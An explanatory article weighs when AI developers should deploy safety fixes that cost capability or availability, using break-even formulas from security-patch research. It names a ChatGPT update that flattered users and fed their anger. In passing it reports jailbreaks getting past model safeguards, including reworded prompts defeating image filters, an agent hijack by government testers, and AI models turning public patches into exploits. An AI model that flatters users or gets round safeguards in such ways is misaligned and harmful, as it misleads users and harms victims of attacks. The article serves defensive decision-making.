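# When AI Developers Should Deploy Safety Fixes That Cost Capability or Availability

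## What is a safety fix for an AI model, and what can it cost?

A safety fix is any change a developer makes to a deployed or nearly deployed AI system to reduce a known risk of harm. Fixes range from adding a sentence to a model's standing instructions to taking the model off the market. Many also affect people who mean no harm, whose requests then fail or are answered more slowly or by a weaker model. A developer that learns of a danger therefore often has to choose between leaving it in place for a while and making the product worse for ordinary users.

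Suppose a security researcher tells an AI company on a Monday that they have found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards (the standing protections in and around it, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests). The jailbreak gets the company's chatbot to write code for breaking into other people's computers. By Tuesday the engineers have a filter that stops the technique, but it also blocks ordinary programming questions, because a request to find a flaw in one's own code looks much like a request to find one in somebody else's. A more precise filter would take two more weeks.

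Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this problem in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller automated system that inspects requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. The company says the classifier stops a reported jailbreak of the model Claude Fable 5 in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks or reroutes is a false positive. Anthropic deliberately allows some false positives by setting its classifiers to catch a band of requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through.

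The exposure window is the time between a weakness becoming usable and an effective fix being in place. If the technique in the invented case began to circulate on the Saturday before the report, Tuesday's crude filter closes the window after three days, while waiting for the better filter leaves it open for seventeen. The company could also ship the crude filter at once and replace it later, which would give programmers two weeks of false positives.

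How much the extra fourteen days matter depends on which requests the jailbreak lets through. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as minor if it only lets through requests inside the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak allows one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests.

### The fixes, from fastest to slowest

Some weaknesses lie in the ordinary software around a model, and developers can often fix a coding error there without making the product less capable or available. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example from ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found two security flaws in it and combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and let them take over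 the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about its protections against biological misuse. Fixing those problems required changes to the product's code and policy enforcement, and more training for the classifiers.

The quickest way to fix a model's behaviour is usually to change its instructions. A chatbot receives a hidden text, the system prompt, before the user's message, and the developer can rewrite that text without changing the model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update led ChatGPT to flatter users and feed their anger and doubts. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night. Such an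 edit is as easy to reverse as to make, but it is only a partial fix because the model itself stays the same. The wording of a prompt can also have unintended effects. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the earlier prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference, which seems to have been part of the problem.

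Changing a classifier can be almost as quick if the developer only moves the threshold at which it blocks, but a stricter threshold blocks more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Teaching the classifier to recognise a new attack takes training, and Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples that training needs. For each of six kinds of jailbreak, they gave the defence one successful example and had a language model write about a thousand imitations as training material. Their best method, further training of an existing classifier, cut the success rate of the same attacks by 99.6% on average, and that of altered versions by 93.6%. All five methods in the study raised the refusal rate on harmless requests, though the best one raised it only slightly. Its increase would probably be larger in deployment, because the harmless requests in the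 test came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as those used in training.

The models in that experiment are now old, but altered attacks still defeat new fixes. In June 2026, researchers at the British security firm Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexually explicit images by slightly changing a popular joke prompt. OpenAI said it had added measures to block such requests, but the researchers replied that small changes of wording still worked, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). A developer can switch off a failed classifier in moments. Narrowing a broad one without letting attacks back in is harder and takes longer, so the first fix available tends to be broad. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with nearly all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)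 describes several weeks of rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, preparing new training data and retraining, after which the company's tests showed about 85% fewer biology questions going to a weaker model.

Fallback means sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that flagged biology requests currently go to Claude Opus 5, and flagged requests about offensive hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8. A developer can set up fallback quickly if it already runs a suitable weaker model with spare capacity, and can remove it by changing the routing. However, the stronger model still answers any request the classifier misses. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, adds that if the weaker model is overloaded, the user gets the refusal after all.

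Feature restrictions are cruder because the developer limits a topic, a tool or a group of users instead of judging each request on its merits. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new limits for teenagers apply even where the question "appears harmless". Developers can also restrict individual customers. OpenAI warns organisations that it may temporarily revoke their access to certain models if their traffic shows enough suspicious hacking activity. A developer that has built the controls in advance can turn a restriction on or off within minutes. The main weakness is that the developer can misidentify users, so that a teenager on a parent's account keeps full access or an adult mistaken for a teenager loses some.

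Rollback means returning the service to an earlier version. The full rollback of the flattering version of ChatGPT began on the Monday after the system prompt change and took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The developer can reverse a rollback by releasing the newer version again. But a rollback only helps against harm that the update introduced. If the old version has the same weakness, as may well be the case with a jailbreak, users lose the update's improvements without gaining any protection.

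Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. It takes weeks or longer, and developers often save it for the next model. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened and tested protections, some of them trained into the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests with hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Retraining may also improve safety without making a model less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra handles unsafe requests better than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. But retraining can create new faults. A training update caused ChatGPT's flattery, and OpenAI's early view was that each change in the update had looked beneficial separately.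 Developers generally undo such a change by going back to the earlier weights.

Withdrawal comes last because it takes the most away from users, although it can be done very quickly. When US export controls were applied to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Access returned on July 1. Taking a hosted model offline stops all misuse and all legitimate use of it through the service, but people can still turn to another company's model.

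### Four kinds of cost

The most visible drawback is the refusal of harmless requests. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the effect varies widely between users. Because nearly every biology question was blocked, a biology teacher could lose most of the model's value while a novelist noticed nothing. Text other than the user's own words can also trigger a refusal, since the classifiers check files, search results and anything else the model reads. Users can even be charged for a false positive. For biology and two other categories, Anthropic charges for a refused request even when the user receives no output, to make mass probing of its safeguards expensive. It says that these are the categories with few false positives.

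Protection also takes computing power and time. Engineers call this overhead and express it as a percentage of what the unprotected system would use. OpenAI added monitoring to all of Astra's work with outside tools, which it said came at "significant compute cost". On some GPT-5.6 models, requests about hacking or biology can trigger an additional check that delays the answer. OpenAI says that after many suspicious requests, the check may run for a time on everything the account sends, whatever the subject. The user may then retry with a faster but less capable model that skips the check.

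Lost ability is harder to see. A fallback answer may be fluent and correct and still worse than the strong model's would have been. Retraining that makes a model more cautious could weaken it in ways that surface only on difficult tasks. Even professionals can struggle to notice a substitution: *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that outside testers of Fable 5 could not readily tell whether they were getting that model or a lesser one. Anthropic's current guide has each response name the model that produced it. That tells users which model answered, though they still have to guess how much better the other answer would have been. (Developers and outside researchers have measured several of these losses, with widely varying results.)

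The fourth cost is lost service, where the user gets nothing. In the extreme case the developer withdraws the model, but a safeguard can also interrupt individual tasks. OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that halts actions it classifies as unauthorised, and the company acknowledges that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks not directly related to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but if a customer's own software calls the model, the task ends.

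These last two costs look very different in a company's statistics. Availability is the share of time or requests for which a service works as promised, and engineers often measure it by counting errors. Anthropic's system returns refusals with status code 200, which means success, and a fallback answer is also recorded as a success. Suppose the classifier sends 80 of 1,000 requests for the strong model to a weaker one and refuses 20. Availability measured this way is 100%, even though the strong model answered only 900 requests. Anthropic therefore advises customers to track refusals separately, because error rates don't include them. By contrast, when OpenAI revokes an organisation's access, the organisation's requests return errors, which do appear in the error rate.

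### Who decides when a fix arrives

With ordinary software, the maker decides when to release a patch, and each customer decides when to install it. Some install it the same night, but others put it off for months because it might break something or slow their machines, a practice known as patch deferral. The exposure window therefore includes both the maker's delay and the customer's.

Most people use the leading AI models as hosted services, where the model runs on the developer's computers or a partner's and the user only sends requests. The second delay can then shrink to almost nothing. When OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night, its hundreds of millions of users did not have to install anything. But a firm that would rather run the risk than lose a feature cannot defer a new classifier on a hosted model, as it could an ordinary patch. The developer weighs the harm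 against the lost capability or availability for everyone at once, including people who only lose from the fix.

Fixes to hosted models do not always reach every customer on the same day. Anthropic's less restrictive biology classifier reached the company's own apps and platform on August 6, 2026, and the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds were to follow. Business customers may also have chosen to stay on one version of a model so that their products keep behaving as they did in testing. Microsoft, whose Foundry service hosts models from OpenAI and others, lets many customers choose between moving to each new default version, moving only when their current version expires, and refusing automatic upgrades. If they refuse, their system stops working when the old version retires. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the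 default. Under these routine rules, a fix trained into a new version might reach one customer within weeks and another only when the old version retires.

Developers have encouraged this stability. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's 2023 assurance that it would make no changes to a pinned version "that impact the outputs". Read literally, this assurance rules out retraining a pinned version to make it safer. A host can still place a new classifier in front of the old model or shut it down early.

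A developer has far less control over a model once its weights are published. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, as with Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, two of the models that Peng and colleagues used. The developer can release a safer version and take the old one off its website, but the copies people saved remain. Users of ordinary software can also decline a patch, but here some of the users may be the people the fix is meant to stop. They can run the model without its classifiers, which are separate programs, and they can train the refusals out of it. The exposure window for their copies may never close, so the developer has to find serious weaknesses before publishing the weights.

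## How can one calculate when a costly fix is worth deploying?

The basic method is to estimate how much capability or availability the fix would sacrifice and how much harm it would prevent, then compare the two. Security researchers did this for ordinary software patches long before AI companies faced the problem. An administrator who installs a patch on the day it comes out may get a faulty one that breaks the system. Waiting gives other people time to discover the fault, but it also gives attackers time to exploit the unpatched weakness. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) expresses this tradeoff as a formula.

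They count t days from the release of the patch. The expected cost of patching on day t is the chance that the patch is faulty, p_fail(t), times the cost of recovering from a faulty patch, plus the fixed cost of installing it. This falls over time, because a patch that thousands of people have used without trouble is probably sound. The expected cost of not patching is the chance of a break-in, p_breach(t), times the cost of recovering from one. It rises as attack tools spread. (Attackers eventually lose interest in an old weakness, but the model ignores that later stretch.) The administrator should patch on the first day when

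p_fail(t) × recovery cost + patching cost ≤ p_breach(t) × breach cost

If installing a patch costs almost nothing, and a break-in costs C times as much to repair as a bad patch, the rule simplifies to p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t). C would be high for a credit bureau and low for a server that only plays music from CDs.

The paper estimates p_fail from 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In 92 cases the vendor never revised its patch, in 20 it revised or withdrew the patch, and in 24 there was no patch to judge. By this measure, about 18% of the patches were faulty. Half of the faults came to light within about 17 days, though one took 500. Shostack, a co-author, later put the finding at about one patch in six, mostly replaced within 30 days or so (Shostack (2004), in *Microsoft and Security*). The curve of resolved problems flattened at around 10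 and 30 days, and the paper advises administrators to patch at one of those two points.

That advice rests on only half of the model. Beattie and colleagues had no usable data on break-ins and left p_breach for each site to work out, as LWN's *When should one apply security patches?* (2002) noted. Their closest evidence was an experiment in which researchers put deliberately vulnerable machines on the internet. Machines with weaknesses that had been public for months were sometimes broken into within a few days, and 10 days would be far too long for an administrator in that position to wait. The model also covers only services that have to keep running, so it leaves out the option of switching them off.

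### Why the crossing point can be the wrong day

Patching on the day the two cost curves cross does not always minimize the expected loss, although Beattie and colleagues say that it "minimizes the total risk of loss". Suppose, for example, that a bad patch and a break-in would do equal damage, and that installation is free. After t days, the risk of a bad patch has fallen from 18% to 0.18e^(-t/10), while the risk that a break-in has already happened has grown by two percentage points a day, to 0.02t. The table gives the expected loss from patching on various days, as a percentage of the damage from one incident.

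| Day of patching | From a bad patch | From a break-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 4.0 | 18.7 |
| 5.3 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 20.0 | 26.6 |

The total expected loss is lowest on day 0, even though the curves cross shortly after day 5. An administrator who waited for the crossing would expect to lose about 18% more than one who patched immediately. During the first day of waiting, the risk of a bad patch falls by 1.7 percentage points and the risk of a break-in rises by 2, so the delay does more harm than good. Each further day does more net harm than the one before, because the risk of a bad patch falls more and more slowly.

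The right comparison is between the rates at which the two risks change. It pays to go on waiting as long as the expected loss from a bad patch is falling faster than the expected loss from a break-in is rising. Writing p′ for the change in p per day, the best day to stop waiting is when

−p_fail′(t) × recovery cost = p_breach′(t) × breach cost

If the right-hand side is already larger on day 0, as in the table, the administrator should patch at once. If the risk of a break-in grew by only half a percentage point a day, the best day to patch would be about day 13 and the curves would cross on day 11 or 12, so following the original rule would do little damage. If the risk grew by a fifth of a point a day, the best day would be about day 22 and the curves would cross around day 17, so the crossing can come too early as well as too late.

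The corrected condition omits the fixed cost of installation because the administrator incurs it whichever day they install the patch. Under this condition, the cost affects only whether to install the patch at all, whereas the original rule treated an expensive installation as a reason to wait.

Later work minimises total loss directly. Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* models the vendor's side of the problem by adding the losses from attacks to the cost of developing and checking the patch, then finding the release date with the lowest total. Releasing earlier is not always better in that model either.

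Ioannidis, Pym and Williams (2012), in *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, also minimise an expected total, but they let organisations have different priorities. Each organisation has targets for confidentiality, availability and spending. The model squares the gap between each target and the outcome, so a gap twice as large counts four times as much, then weights the squares and adds them up. Patches arrive at random and reveal weaknesses of varying severity. The organisation can wait for its next scheduled round of patching or pay extra to patch early.

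One study repeatedly simulated a year of patches for two types of organisation. For its networks, the military organisation gave confidentiality a weight of 0.9 and availability 0.5, while the financial firm gave both 0.5. When an unscheduled patch cost three times as much as a scheduled one, the military organisation waited at most half a day to apply a network patch, and the financial firm at most three and a half days. For patches to individual computers, which came more often and mattered less, the longest waits were 6 and 10 days. The weights and costs came from conversations with practitioners, so these waits shouldn't be taken as recommendations. But they show how two competent organisations could face the same threat and rightly wait different lengths of time. *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* similarly finds that some policies based only on elapsed time or severity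 are never the best choice, and that no single policy suits every system.

An AI developer using these models may undercount harm to other people. A bank that leaves its own network unpatched bears much of the loss from a break-in, but if a chatbot helps someone attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on people who had no say in the company's decision. Ioannidis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that software vendors left to themselves release patches less often than would be best for society. A calculation of whether a fix ought to be deployed has to count the harm to everyone, as well as the fix's cost to everyone, including users whose harmless requests fail.

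### The break-even probability for an AI fix

Installing a new classifier on a hosted model may cost little, but users go on paying for it every day that it runs. Let c be that daily cost, including false positives, overhead and lost ability. Let L be the loss if the harm occurs, r the share of the risk that the fix removes, and p the chance on any given day that the harm would occur without the fix. The fix prevents an expected loss of p × r × L a day, so it is worth having when

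p > c / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. This form isolates p, usually the hardest number to estimate, so a developer can first calculate how likely the harm would have to be to justify the fix and then ask whether it is that likely.

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied this method to the extra $75 billion a year that the United States was spending on domestic security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They assumed that the spending halved the risk of an attack like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which they estimated cost about $500 million. The spending would then break even only if there would otherwise have been 300 such attacks a year ($75 billion divided by half of $500 million), which they considered implausible.

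Suppose an AI developer's broad classifier would block 100,000 harmless requests a day, and each blocked request would cost the user and the company $2 in total, so c is $200,000 a day. The classifier would remove 90% of the risk of a misuse that would do $1 billion of damage. The break-even probability is 200,000 / (0.9 × 1,000,000,000), or about 1 in 4,500 a day, and the developer should deploy the classifier if it thinks the daily risk without it is higher. At the break-even probability, the chance of at least one such misuse in a year would be about 8%.

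If the developer makes the classifier more precise, so that its daily cost falls by 85%, to $30,000, with no loss of protection, the break-even probability drops to 1 in 30,000 a day, or a little over 1% a year. (Anthropic's revision of Fable 5's biology classifier cut rerouted questions by about as much, though the cost to users may not have fallen by the same share.) Reducing false positives therefore makes a fix worth deploying against much less likely dangers.

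A developer can easily overestimate r by measuring the wrong thing. A classifier may stop 99% of attempts with one jailbreak and still remove much less than 99% of the risk, because attackers can alter the jailbreak or use another company's model. If the classifier in the example removed only 10% of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 1 in 500 a day.

Unlike the rule of Beattie and colleagues, this one finds the point where the fix's daily benefit equals its daily cost. The developer can switch the fix on when the benefit exceeds the cost and off when it no longer does. The answer can change within a week, because p may be far below break-even while only the researcher who reported a jailbreak knows the method, and far above it once the method is circulating on a forum.

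The developer also has to have a fix ready by then. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes time to prepare one in its plan for a hypothetical AI company. After release, paid testers keep looking for ways past the safeguards, and the company uses the time they need to estimate the expected harm. It has to act before the estimate passes a fixed limit, by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. The plan allows a month for this, a figure the paper describes as arbitrary. The company therefore compares the limit with the risk it forecasts a month ahead, assuming in the worst case that the safeguards suddenly stop working. If the company had a filter it could switch on in an hour, it could let the estimated risk come much closer to the limit before acting.

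### A broad fix now or a narrow one later

The company in the earlier example could ship a crude filter on Tuesday or a more precise one two weeks later. If shipping the crude filter would not delay the precise one, the company only has to decide whether to run the crude filter for those two weeks. With the invented figures, doing so costs $2.8 million and prevents fourteen days of expected loss. Both amounts grow in proportion to the number of days, so the break-even probability is still 1 in 4,500 a day. The prospect of a better fix is therefore not in itself a reason to leave the weakness open.

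One-off costs make a short deployment less attractive. If launching and then replacing the crude filter cost another $1 million in engineers' time and disruption to customers, the break-even probability would rise to about 1 in 3,300 a day. If the same engineers have to build both filters, work on the crude one also delays the precise one. A developer can avoid much of this by preparing crude filters before it needs them.

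System administrators knew a variant of this approach in 2002. In a comment on LWN's article, a reader who had run security for a small internet provider described blocking malicious traffic at the router while other people tried out Microsoft's patch. The reader advised accepting some loss of function from a temporary workaround if it allowed time to see whether the real patch was reliable.

When the precise filter arrives, it may protect slightly less well than the crude one. Suppose it removes 85% of the risk instead of 90% and costs $30,000 a day instead of $200,000. Switching saves $170,000 a day but gives up five percentage points of protection against a $1 billion loss. The precise filter is the better choice unless the chance of that loss without any filter exceeds about 1 in 300 a day. Below that threshold, the developer should switch without waiting for equal protection, even though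 some attacks that the crude filter blocked will get through.

### Gradual rollout

A new filter may also have a fault that testing missed. Developers often guard against this by releasing a change to a small share of traffic first and widening it if nothing goes wrong. Beattie and colleagues noted that their own advice to wait would work much less well if everyone followed it, because nobody would be finding the faults. A developer of a hosted model avoids this problem because it can choose which 5% of traffic gets the change first.

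The price is another day of exposure for the other 95%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the filter has a fault that would cost $7 million if it reached everyone, and that a one-day trial would reveal it. Holding back the full release then avoids an expected $700,000 of damage from the fault, as well as the filter's ordinary cost of $200,000 for that day. It gives up a day of protection worth p × $900 million. The two sides are equal when p is 1 in 1,000. (Each figure applies to 95% of the traffic, so the share cancels.)

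With these invented numbers, a developer would leave the filter off if the daily risk is below roughly 1 in 4,500, introduce it gradually if the risk is between that and 1 in 1,000, and release it to everyone at once if the risk is higher. The case for an immediate full release is slightly stronger if attackers can keep opening new accounts until they get one without the filter, because a partial release then protects hardly anyone.

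### Waiting, and harms that cannot be undone

Waiting has value when new information is on the way. Ioannidis and colleagues compare patching to using an American option, a financial contract that lets its holder buy or sell at an agreed price on any day until it expires. A holder who uses the option early gives up the chance to see what happens next. They also cite a "wait-and-see" approach to security spending, in which a firm defers an investment until it knows more about the threat.

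The value of waiting for more information before deploying an AI fix depends on whether the developer can reverse the fix. Suppose a company will learn in three days whether a jailbreak gives attackers any real help. For now, it thinks there is a 50% chance that the jailbreak is harmless and a 50% chance that it creates a daily risk of 1 in 1,000 of a $1 billion loss. Retraining the model would remove 90% of the risk at a one-off cost of $20 million. Waiting three days would save the $20 million in half of the cases, or $10 million on average, and add an expected loss of $1.35 million from the extra exposure, so the company should wait.

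A broad filter that removes the same 90% costs $600,000 over the three days and prevents the same $1.35 million. The company has no reason to wait for the results before switching it on, because it can remove the filter if the jailbreak turns out to be harmless. The filter also makes it safer to take time deciding whether to retrain.

The harm from delaying a fix is often permanent. Once a user has copied instructions for a weapon, a later filter cannot retrieve them, and the attack might come years after the leak. For this kind of danger, p should be the daily chance that the dangerous information gets out, and L should include all the harm that may follow, discounted for the chance that nobody ever uses the information. A company that counted only the attacks it expected during the exposure window would greatly underestimate the harm of a three-day delay.

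Some of the losses from a fix are permanent too. Switching a filter off restores the service but does not bring back a customer who has left or undo a researcher's missed deadline. If most of the losses come in the first hours and the company cannot recover them, the decision to deploy the filter resembles the retraining decision, and waiting for better information becomes more attractive.

### Can anyone estimate such small probabilities?

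These calculations are easy with invented numbers, but with a real danger the developer may be unable to tell a chance of 1 in 4,500 a day from one of 1 in 45,000, particularly if the event has never happened. A large enough loss can also justify almost any fix. If L in the example were $100 billion, the classifier would be worth deploying at a probability of 1 in 450,000 a day, and nobody could check an estimate that small against experience.

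Officials who use break-even analysis may also underestimate the danger. US agencies often use the method for benefits that are hard to measure, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended the practice. He discusses a rule on rear visibility in cars, which the government justified partly by harms it could not price, such as the anguish of parents who accidentally kill their own child. Farber (2014) replied in *Breaking Bad?* that the method may fail in the hardest cases. Officials may see that the most likely level of harm is below the break-even point and ignore a small chance that it is vastly higher. Years without a disaster then strengthen their belief that none will come. Farber's examples of dangers that officials failed to foresee include a tsunami causing nuclear meltdowns and terrorists using passenger jets as weapons.

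The arithmetic supports Farber's warning. Suppose a misuse would probably cost $10 million but has a 2% chance of costing $50 billion. If a developer used the $10 million figure, the break-even probability for its $200,000 classifier would be 1 in 45 a day. If it used the average loss, about $1 billion, the break-even probability would be 1 in 4,500 a day. The formula is correct if L is the average over all outcomes, but that average depends almost entirely on the rare disaster, which is the part people estimate worst.

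One reply is that the developer only needs to know whether p is above or below the break-even point, not its exact value. Sometimes every plausible estimate falls on the same side, and Farber accepts that the method works then. If the estimates fall on both sides, one of his suggestions is to take a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Suppose the experts' estimates in the invented example range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 a day. The broad classifier is worth deploying if the developer gives the pessimistic estimate a weight of at least 22%. For the more precise classifier, which costs $30,000 a day, a weight of just over 3% is enough. Data cannot settle which weight to use, because that depends on how cautious the developer should be, but the choice matters less when the fix is cheaper.

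Researchers have also tried to estimate the probabilities. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) multiplied estimates of how many people have the necessary skills, how many would try to make a virus, how many would be stopped, and how often an attack would start an epidemic. Righetti estimated a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, rising to 1.0% if AI systems could coach people with science degrees through the laboratory work and the planning, with no further protections in place. Righetti values the increase at about $100 billion a year in expected deaths.

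To use this figure for a single fix, a developer would need to know what share of the added risk comes from its own model. If that share were 1% and the fix removed 90% of it, the fix would be worth about $2.5 million a day, far more than the hypothetical cost of $200,000. However, Righetti's central estimate of 14,000 yearly deaths in the AI scenario has a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. If the benefit shrank in proportion to the lowest figure, the fix would be worth only about $200,000 a day, roughly equal to its cost.

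Other forecasters have produced broadly similar estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed Righetti's work gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%, respectively, for the lone attacker. This agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, because people who read the same research can share the same mistakes, and there are almost no past events to test the estimates against.

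Forecasters do revise these estimates when they see new evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak after seeing the results of a randomised trial that tested whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. After they had also seen one another's forecasts, their answers moved closer together. The trial dates from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A developer could still decide in advance which test results would move its estimate of p across the break-even point.

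Another option is to limit the risk without weighing it against the cost of the fix. Farber mentions rules that keep the odds of a specified disaster below a set level, and the fixed limit in Clymer and colleagues' plan is one such rule. Under this kind of rule, a company can't avoid a costly fix by inflating c, but someone still has to estimate the risk and choose the limit. A limit set without considering cost can also require a fix that does more harm to legitimate users than it prevents.

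A developer that leaves a fix off is acting as if p were below c/(rL), even if it refuses to estimate p. Some choices don't depend on p. If two fixes remove the same share of the risk, the one that burdens users less is better however likely the disaster is, so a developer can look for a less burdensome fix even when it cannot agree on how large the danger is.

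## Why do organisations put off security patches?

Organisations that run ordinary software often take weeks to install a security patch, even when criminals are already exploiting the weakness. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* gives the main figures from the 2026 edition of the Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual study by the telecoms company Verizon. In the year to October 2025, the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Verizon also studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that a US government catalogue lists as already exploited, down from 38%.

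Attackers are much faster by one widely quoted measure. Google's security researchers calculate the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the weakness it fixes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives this average as 63 days in 2018, -1 day in 2024 and an estimated -7 days in 2025. A negative number means attacks began, on average, before the patch was available.

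But most vulnerabilities are not attacked before a patch exists. The average covers only exploited vulnerabilities, and a few that attackers used secretly for months can lower it substantially. Suppose one vulnerability is first attacked 100 days before its patch is released, and three others are first attacked 10, 20 and 42 days after their patches. The mean is -7 days, yet an administrator who installed each patch within a week of its release would have been in time for three of the four.

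*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) instead reports the median time from a vulnerability's publication to the first evidence of an attack, using data from the security firm VulnCheck. The median was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. For about 23% of the exploited vulnerabilities, attacks had begun by the day of publication, so no customer could have patched them in time. Prompt patching would have helped with most of the others.

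Delays in patching matter more than they used to. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with a software vulnerability. Vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years.

Organisations are patching more, but the number of vulnerabilities they need to patch has grown faster. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analysed more than a billion records that the security company Qualys had supplied to Verizon. The number of instances of known-exploited vulnerabilities rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations closed more instances than ever, and the median time from detecting one to closing it stayed at 9 days. (Verizon's figure of 43 days measures the time until a vulnerability is fully patched.) But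 35% of instances were still open four weeks after the government listed the vulnerability, up from 27% a year earlier. Qualys sells tools that automate this work, and Abbasi concludes that organisations need more automation, but other evidence also shows the growth in volume. Microsoft's monthly update for July 2026 fixed a record 622 vulnerabilities, up from the previous record of 206 in June (CyberScoop, 2026).

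### Has AI shortened the exposure window?

AI has not shortened the exposure window overall, and in some cases has lengthened it. The window gets longer if AI helps attackers start sooner while organisations patch at the same speed as before. AI can also prevent the window from opening by helping a software maker find and fix a weakness before any attacker knows of it. However, none of the figures above shows customers installing patches faster.

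The 2025 data provide little evidence about the effect of AI. Kutscher (2026) wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reported that Verizon's researchers also blamed the rise in exploitation more on slow patching than on AI. In its own press release, Verizon made the stronger claim that AI had cut the time for defence from months to hours, but it also acknowledged that the data predated the latest models.

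The evidence from 2026 is stronger, especially for weaknesses that already have a patch. A patch shows which lines of code were faulty, and AI models have become good at using that information to work out an attack. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on the web browser Firefox. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes some fixes in the public code before sending users an update. GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent releases. It needed about $1,000 of computing power to build an attack that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who just loaded a web page.

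Criminals are using similar methods. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a system that Google discovered in November. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from a venture capital firm, relays the security company GreyNoise's account of an attack on print-management software at the end of August. One person directed a few hundred AI agents, which wrote attacks for two bugs that had been public for four days. The agents broke into the first organisation in under four hours and eventually compromised 395, half of them schools. An organisation that took 43 days to patch would still have been vulnerable when the attack began.

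Attackers may not always need the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relays a programmer's report that AI agents had found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, well before the public fix. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown weakness, though their own errors probably spoiled it.

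Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities has also risen. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's monthly averages imply that attacks on previously unknown weaknesses rose from 8 to 11 a month, while attacks on already public ones rose from about 3 to 6 or 7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and exploitation. Google thinks AI may explain the increase in attacks on already public weaknesses but has not established that it does.

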